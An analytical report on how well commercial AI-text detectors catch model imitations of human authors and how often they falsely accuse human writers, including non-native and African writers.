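In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors: Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's May 2026 model and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two passages for each author. For the first, the prompt included samples of the author's work and asked for something new in the same style. For the second, the prompt was a short, ordinary request on the same topic that didn't mention the author. The same model wrote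 both passages on the same topic, so topic can't explain a difference in detection between them.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
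| Imitations missed, science | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors were nearly perfect on ordinary AI text, but they missed an average of 38 of the 297 imitations, or about 13%. Most of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses were in scientific writing. Outside science, Pangram missed 5 of 198 imitations and GPTZero missed 8.

Pangram and GPTZero can label a document "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch counted these verdicts as misses because a model had written every word. They account for 12 of Pangram's 30 misses and 6 of GPTZero's 32. If mixed verdicts counted as detections, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%.

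The results also depend on which model did the imitating. Pangram and GPTZero did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, while Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5's scientific passages. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33, and those 16 were more than half of all its misses. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

Epoch's data don't show why science is harder. One possible reason is that scientific writing follows strict conventions, so scientists write more like one another, and a model that has learned the conventions writes more like them. But the conventions alone don't make a model's text undetectable. When models were given ordinary requests for scientific text, Pangram and Originality.ai missed none of the 99 passages and GPTZero missed one.

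Scientific text can also get past a detector without imitating an author. When Ren and colleagues tested Pangram in spring 2026, abstracts written by GPT-5.4 got past it. That failure probably had more to do with the model being new to the detector, since Pangram's version 3.3.2 greatly reduced it. Epoch used the same version, which still had trouble with the imitations.

### Famous authors and everyone else

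Epoch's writers may be unusually easy to imitate. They are well known and had published a lot before 2022, so the models had probably been trained on much of their work before being given the samples in the request.

Models recognise some writers far better than others. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how familiar it was with various authors, then gave it texts to attribute. It correctly named the author of 92% of the stories by writers it had rated as well known, and of under 2% of the texts by people it had rated as completely unknown. A model that can't recognise a student's writing has less to draw on when it imitates that student, although recognising a style isn't the same as reproducing it.

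*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate everyday authors and found that models given a few examples still struggled to reproduce a person's implicit style. Epoch's 13% may therefore overstate how often detectors miss imitations of ordinary people. It's hard to be sure, because the study used older models, and a poor imitation of one student could still read like some other human.

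None of the three detection companies seems to have replied publicly to Epoch's study, and The Decoder's news report on the results, *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, doesn't include a response from them. Pangram released version 4 soon after Epoch's test, but no one appears to have published a test of that version on the imitations.

### Models trained on one author's books

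*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of famous authors with imitations by trained writers. Twenty-eight people from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the human writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed description of the new excerpt's content.

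The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers were imitating. Each copy wrote one excerpt. The researchers ran all the texts through Pangram and GPTZero, counting a text as AI-generated only if it scored at least 0.9.

| Text | Number of excerpts | Pangram labelled AI | GPTZero labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
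| By trained writers | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| By models following instructions | 150 | 97% | 91% |
| By models fine-tuned on one author | 30 | 3% | 0% |

Pangram caught only one of the 30 excerpts, or 3%. The sample is small, but the drop is far too large to be chance. If Pangram could catch more than about a sixth of such texts, it would be unlikely to catch just one in 30. The strict threshold may account for part of the drop, since it would count an excerpt from a fine-tuned model as human even if the excerpt scored 0.8.

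If the model had copied passages of, say, Margaret Atwood's prose, a detector would have been right to label them human, and the result could have been meaningless. The researchers checked for copying and found no verbatim passages from the training books and only a small overlap in wording with the original excerpts.

The instructed models had four times as many samples as the models in Epoch's study, plus a description of the style, and Pangram still caught nearly all of their excerpts. That agrees with Epoch's results for fiction, where Pangram caught 98 of 99 imitations. So in literary writing, training on the author's books removes much of the assistant's style, but examples in a prompt don't seem to.

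Prompting with samples and fine-tuning have different effects because only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning on a novelist's books is in effect distillation with a human teacher. It moves the model towards text that detectors should label human, whereas distillation from Claude moves it towards text that they already label AI.

The readers' judgements suggest that the habits had become rarer, and that fine-tuning hadn't just exploited a weakness in the two detectors. The trained writers also judged pairs of excerpts without knowing who or what had written them, and strongly preferred the human excerpts to those by the instructed models. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that, after fine-tuning, these writers would pick the AI excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style.

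Before the models were fine-tuned, these readers liked an excerpt less the more confident Pangram was that AI had written it. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of that link before fine-tuning and about 1% afterward, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Readers apparently disliked some of the same habits that detectors use to identify AI text.

Whether today's detectors would do better is unknown. Pangram has released several versions since the study, but apparently no one has published a retest of the 30 excerpts. Epoch's results for Pangram 3.3.2 can't substitute for a retest, because the models Epoch tested had no extra training on the authors' writing.

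### Copied assistants and tuned models

A thousand models copied from a few assistants may be easier to detect than a few models tuned to individual human writers. As an original example, suppose 100 people each write 1% of all human text, in styles so distinct that nobody could confuse them. If a model is tuned to write exactly like one of them, a detector can catch it only by also flagging that person's writing, which is 1% of all human text. Catching ten such models, each tuned to a different person, means flagging 10% of human text, and catching 100 means flagging all of it.

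Copies of an assistant don't make detection harder in this way. The bound for many models in the theory section implies that a detector that already covers Claude would handle a thousand perfect copies of Claude equally well.

There is reasonable evidence that detectors work on text from large numbers of similar assistants. Emi and Spero left seven open models out of Pangram's training. One was OpenChat 3.5, which, like Vicuna, was trained partly on ChatGPT conversations, and Pangram detected all of its texts. More recently, Masrour and colleagues found that Pangram 3.3.2 separated text by 26 models further from human text at each successive layer they examined, though none of those models was new to the detector.

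The most current evidence doesn't directly show how often Pangram detects Kimi K3's writing. Pangram 4.1 detected nearly all the fully AI-written texts that Desai and colleagues gave it, but those weren't the texts from the attribution test, in which detectors attributed Kimi K3's writing to Claude.

The evidence on tuned models comes mostly from those 30 excerpts, which are all short and literary and all come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Longer text from a tuned model might be easier to detect. Aerts explains that Pangram's detector places a text on a kind of map by comparing it with known texts, and that more words make its position more precise.

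Real models tuned to an author's style also imitate it imperfectly and may keep traces of the original assistant. Shi and colleagues' PhantomHunter relies on such traces, but they tested it on models tuned to particular subjects, not to one person's style.

No study seems to have compared the two groups using the same detector, threshold and kind of text. It would also help to train a detector on text by models tuned to some authors and test it on text by models tuned to others. If it caught the other models' text without flagging the authors' own books, the tuned models would have to share some trace of the assistant they started from, and one detector could cover them all. If it failed, each new author could be a separate problem. There could be many such authors, since fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost Chakrabarty and colleagues a median of $81 per author.

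A detector may also be able to use a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. Desai and colleagues' prompted detectors judged who had come up with these ideas as well. In one set of stories, people had retold a language model's plots in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories and in none of the fully human texts in the sample. GPT-6.1 Sol attributed them to AI in 72% of the retold stories and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%, so most detectors can't yet rely on this clue.

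A model tuned to imitate a novelist might likewise match the novelist's prose but still construct plots the way an AI assistant does. Chakrabarty and colleagues' excerpts couldn't show whether this is so, because the instructions to each model specified what should happen, based on a passage the author had written.

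## Do more models mean more false accusations of human writers?

So far, new models have not led to more false accusations, at least with the best detectors. Those detectors now cover dozens of new models, and their false positive rates have fallen since 2023. But nearly all the evidence comes from text that people wrote before ChatGPT, and people may write differently now.

A new model can't raise the false positive rate unless somebody changes the detector. In spring 2026, when Pangram's detector was missing text by new OpenAI and Anthropic models, the company could have caught more of it by lowering the threshold, but that would also have flagged more human text. Adding a separate test for each model family also flags more human text, as the earlier example with 30 tests showed. Retraining can avoid the problem if the new model's text differs from human writing in some way that the old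 detector didn't use. When Pangram released version 3.3, it promised never to reduce its overall miss rate by flagging more human writing.

### What the rates mean for 100,000 essays

Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays, of which AI wrote 10%. A detector with 97% recall flags 9,700 of the 10,000 AI essays and misses 300. The number of students it wrongly accuses depends on the false positive rate:

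| False positive rate | Human essays flagged, of 90,000 | AI essays flagged, of 10,000 | Share of flagged essays that people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,700 | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,700 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9,700 | 0.09% |

If AI wrote 1% of 100,000 essays, a detector that catches 97% of AI essays and has a 1% false positive rate would flag 970 AI essays and 990 human ones, so just over half of the accused writers would be innocent. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 10 human essays.

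Universities also check the same students repeatedly. If errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation when the detector's false positive rate is 1%, and a 0.4% chance when it is 0.01%. In practice, a detector that mistakes a student's style for AI once will probably do so again, so a few students would face repeated accusations and most would face none.

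Organisations already act on these verdicts. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) reports that the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, announced it was rejecting 18% of submitted papers, which Pangram had detected as fully AI-generated, and following up with authors about another 13%. The conference had asked for papers "substantially written by human authors".

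### What it costs to cover one more model

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured the trade-off on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four models. They start from a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate that a user will accept. For each detector, they find the threshold that meets the cap on these passages and then count the AI texts it misses. These are the miss rates for two of the detectors:

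| Model that wrote the text | Originality.ai, cap 0.01% | Originality.ai, cap 0.5% | Originality.ai, cap 1% | Originality.ai, cap 5% | Pangram, cap 0.01% | Pangram, cap 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.3% | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

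Suppose the university wants to miss no more than 10% of any model's essays. If its students used only Gemini 2.0 Flash, Originality.ai could meet that target under the strictest cap. To cover GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as well, the university might have to accept a false positive rate of about 0.5%. To also cover Claude Opus 4, it would have to accept a rate between 1% and 5%. At the rates Jabarian and Imas measured under these caps, the number of wrongly accused students would rise from about 45 to as many as 500, and then to more than 900.

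The human essays are the same in all three cases, so the extra accusations come from having to catch a model whose text is harder for Originality.ai to separate from human text. The worry about covering more models is therefore justified for this detector. With Pangram, the strictest cap was enough for all four models, and adding Opus 4 did not increase false accusations.

However, the test has too few passages to show whether a detector meets the strictest cap, 0.01%. One error in 1,992 human passages is a rate of 0.05%, and each detector flagged one under that cap.

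GPTZero's detector flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With false accusations capped at 1% of human passages, it missed at most 2.9% of any model's texts, but with a 0.5% cap it missed all of them. Some human passages must have shared the highest score with the AI texts, so no threshold could clear those passages without also clearing every AI text.

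More than half of the human passages were excerpts from novels. The rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants, with no student essays. The detectors made more errors on very short texts. Among human-written Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9% and GPTZero flagged 3.0%.

### The lowest rates so far

The largest recent independent count of false positives is from December 2026, although one of its authors works at Pangram. Desai and colleagues ran detectors on 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human-written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 0.1%, and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15%, which would mean 1,935 false accusations in the university example.

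Zero errors doesn't mean a rate of zero. If a detector's true false positive rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ independent texts is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. For 9,687 texts, this limit is 0.03%, so Pangram's result is compatible with as many as 28 false accusations among 90,000 human essays. One error is compatible with about 44. The test is therefore too small to show whether Pangram or Gemini 4 Carbon is safer for human writers.

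The texts include student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, academic papers, and 657 essays by people learning English. Desai and colleagues left out another 2,002 texts that their sources had labelled human. These were every non-English text and the English web pages that seemed to contain machine translation or AI-written summaries.

The detectors did worse on the 2,002 texts that were left out. The paper's overall accuracy figures include these texts, and the difference from the figures without them implies that Pangram flagged roughly 12 (0.6%), Gemini 4 Carbon roughly 34 (1.7%), and Opus 5.5 roughly 72 (3.6%). Some of these flags may be correct, since the researchers suspected that machines had helped to produce the texts. Still, a near-zero false-positive rate on clean English prose doesn't guarantee a similar rate for someone writing in Polish or Hindi.

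Detectors are also more likely to misclassify unusual kinds of human writing. The model card for Pangram 3.3, by Masrour and colleagues, gives false positive rates for about 474,000 human texts. These rates imply roughly 190 errors in total, a third of them on poems, which made up less than 3% of the texts. The card also warns about bullet-point lists, instructions, templated writing and dense equations.

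Detectors can also mislabel texts that a person only partly wrote. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer spliced human and AI passages together, and Pangram labelled one text 100% AI although people had written three-quarters of it. In dozens of trials he never got a mixed result. Pangram was right that the text contained AI writing, but its label wrongly implied that no person had written any of it.

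### Have the rates risen or fallen?

The clearest comparison is between two versions of GPTZero run on the same 1,992 human-written passages from Jabarian and Imas. The earlier version flagged about 14 as AI-written in 2025, and the company later reported that its December 2025 version flagged one. The passages had been available for some months by then, so the company may have used them to find and fix errors.

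Pangram's false positive rate fell too. Version 4 wrongly flags one human text in 24,000 by the company's count, and eesel AI reports that the previous version flagged 14 times as many. The miss rate also fell, so the detector must have become better at telling human and AI text apart, since raising the threshold alone would not have reduced misses. Pangram also reports no meaningful correlation between a model's release date and how easily version 4 detects its text.

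Not every detector has improved like this. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5. In 2026, Epoch AI found that it flagged 19 of 495 human passages (3.8%), all written before ChatGPT. The two tests used different passages, so the detector may not have become worse. But a university that relied on the 2025 figure would have expected one error in 900 human texts and could have got one in 26. Detectors trained on few kinds of human writing can do far worse, as the confident errors in Shen and colleagues' tests show.

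### When people write like the models

False positives can also rise with no change to the detector if people start to write more like AI. Suppose the scores of human texts follow a bell curve, and the detector's threshold flags the top 0.01%. If people pick up enough AI phrasing to raise every score by half a standard deviation, the detector flags 0.064%, or 58 of the 90,000 human essays instead of 9. If scores rise by one standard deviation, it flags about 290. Anyone who tested the detector on texts written before the shift would still measure a false positive rate of 0.01%.

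Published writing has changed. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, reports that "delve" appeared 10 to 100 times as often on the medical research site PubMed as it had a few years before. Askitas (2025), in *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication*, found a marked shift in the style of economics abstracts after ChatGPT's release.

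Neither result shows that people have started to imitate AI. Many of the abstracts probably contain text that a model wrote or edited, and flagging them isn't a false positive in the ordinary sense. Unscripted speech would be a better test for imitation, since people rarely read a chatbot's answers aloud in conversation.

Human style also changes for other reasons, and those changes can cause errors on their own. A detector that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged about twice as many abstracts from 2020 as from 2010 as AI-written, even though ChatGPT did not exist yet.

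Human readers also make false accusations, often without software. A 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, quoted in a blog post by the company Pangram, found that people with little experience of AI text attribute anything in a neutral tone to AI, and much formal human writing has that tone. The University of Calgary (2025) discourages the use of detectors, partly because of false positives, and suggests looking for telltale phrases such as "it's important to". It acknowledges that many people use these phrases without AI.

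As more models share a style, more readers learn to associate it with machines. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang describes working for days on a proposal and being asked to rewrite it "with a more human touch". He agrees that his structured, balanced sentences resemble a chatbot's.

### Non-native and African writers

The dispute about bias began with a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford. They found that seven widely used detectors repeatedly labelled essays by non-native English speakers as AI, but classified native speakers' essays more accurately. They warned that such detectors could penalise people whose language is less varied or more predictable. Detectors that treat predictable wording as a sign of AI are naturally prone to this error.

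Later tests on learners' essays had much better results. Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays by non-native speakers from Liang and colleagues' study, according to its model card, though Pangram also warns there that companies can easily train on public benchmarks. A detector with a true error rate of about 3% could also make no errors on 91 essays. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 657 learner essays in Desai and colleagues' collection, which is stronger evidence and puts the likely upper limit on the error rate at just under 0.5%.

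In August 2026 Timi Olagunju made a different argument in Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*. He wrote about Jerry Falade, a Nigerian novelist in the US whose first book reportedly attracted an offer of more than $2 million before his agents withdrew the book over doubts about how he had written it. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. Olagunju argues that schools in former British colonies taught generations of Africans to write correct, formal, carefully structured English, and that editors and detectors now mistake this style for AI writing.

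Liang and colleagues were worried about writers with a limited vocabulary, while Olagunju is worried about polished ones. In Jabarian and Imas's data, all four models used a more varied vocabulary than people did in every genre, and the stylometric footprint study found the same trait in most models. A detector that uses this clue is therefore more likely to mistake rich, formal writing for AI text than a learner's simple writing. Good results on learners' essays don't show that polished writers are safe from false accusations.

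One popular theory would make his concern more serious. Willison recounts the journalist Alex Hern's suggestion that models may have picked up words like "delve" from workers in countries such as Nigeria, whom AI companies paid to compare answers. If that's right, the models' style is unusually close to formal Nigerian English, which makes the two harder for detectors to tell apart. The theory is plausible, but Willison presents it only as a theory.

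The other side's best evidence is a test of the magazine's own articles. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that the blogger Cremieux ran 150 *Pan African Review* articles through Pangram. Pangram flagged none from before 2024, some from 2024, and many more from 2025 and 2026. If an African formal education made writing look like AI, Pangram should have flagged the older articles too. Pangram's chief executive said the company hadn't trained on the magazine.

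This is good evidence against the idea that Pangram generally mistakes formal African English for AI. It fits the experience of a writer in OlongoAfrica's *AI Writes. I Bleed*, whose old work came back as 100% human, including its most rigid and clunky parts. But the sample is small. Even if all 150 articles were from before 2024, zero flags would be compatible with a false positive rate of 2%, which is far too high for a publisher to use the detector as evidence against an author.

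Whitcomb thinks the later rise shows that writers are using AI. That is the most likely explanation, though there would also be a rise if people had begun to imitate AI. Pangram also labelled Olagunju's article 100% AI, but this can't settle the argument, because he disputes that such verdicts are reliable.

The critics' case is better supported for cruder measurements. The Brief (2026) summarises Wu and Yao's study of estimates of AI use in journal abstracts. A single method for all countries and fields misclassified ordinary differences in style as AI text and greatly overestimated AI use in some regions. Estimates were much more accurate with a separate baseline for each country and field.

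### Why recent writing is hard to use as proof

The date of an article from 2015 is enough to show that a chatbot didn't write it, but researchers need other evidence that a text from 2026 is human. They can't use a detector's verdict as that evidence. If they remove every article that Pangram flags and call the rest human, Pangram's false positive rate on the remaining articles is zero by definition.

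Desai and colleagues ran into this problem with news articles from November 2026. Of the 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% and Opus 5.5 flagged 3.4%. Each rate is more than 30 times the same model's rate on the trusted texts. Journalists may now write more like AI, the two models may be worse at judging recent news, or Pangram may have missed some AI articles. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right because they didn't know who wrote the articles.

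Old texts may also be easier for a prompted detector to classify. In 9.5% of cases, Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models. These dates seem to have made little difference to the results, though. Replacing every year with 2026 in 190 texts changed at most four of its verdicts on prose, the same number that changed between two runs on the unaltered texts.

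Detection companies face the same shortage of reliable recent text. According to an online summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), Pangram expects clean new human writing to become hard to find and plans to rely more on text from before 2023 and on newer writing from people it trusts. If human style keeps changing, most of the company's examples will show how people used to write.

Researchers could collect new essays in supervised rooms without internet access, or ask writers to record their drafts as they work. Whitcomb ran a similar test on a smaller scale, using about 10,000 words of his own recent, unpublished blog posts, and Pangram flagged none of them. But the test covered only one writer, and readers can't verify that he wrote the posts unaided.

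An accused writer has the same difficulty. Olagunju wants publishers to examine drafts, research files and document histories, and never to act on a detector's score alone. That would protect writers who keep such records. Falade's agents said they could no longer authenticate how his manuscript had developed "from origin to completion". An honest novelist who had overwritten the same file for three years might not satisfy them either.
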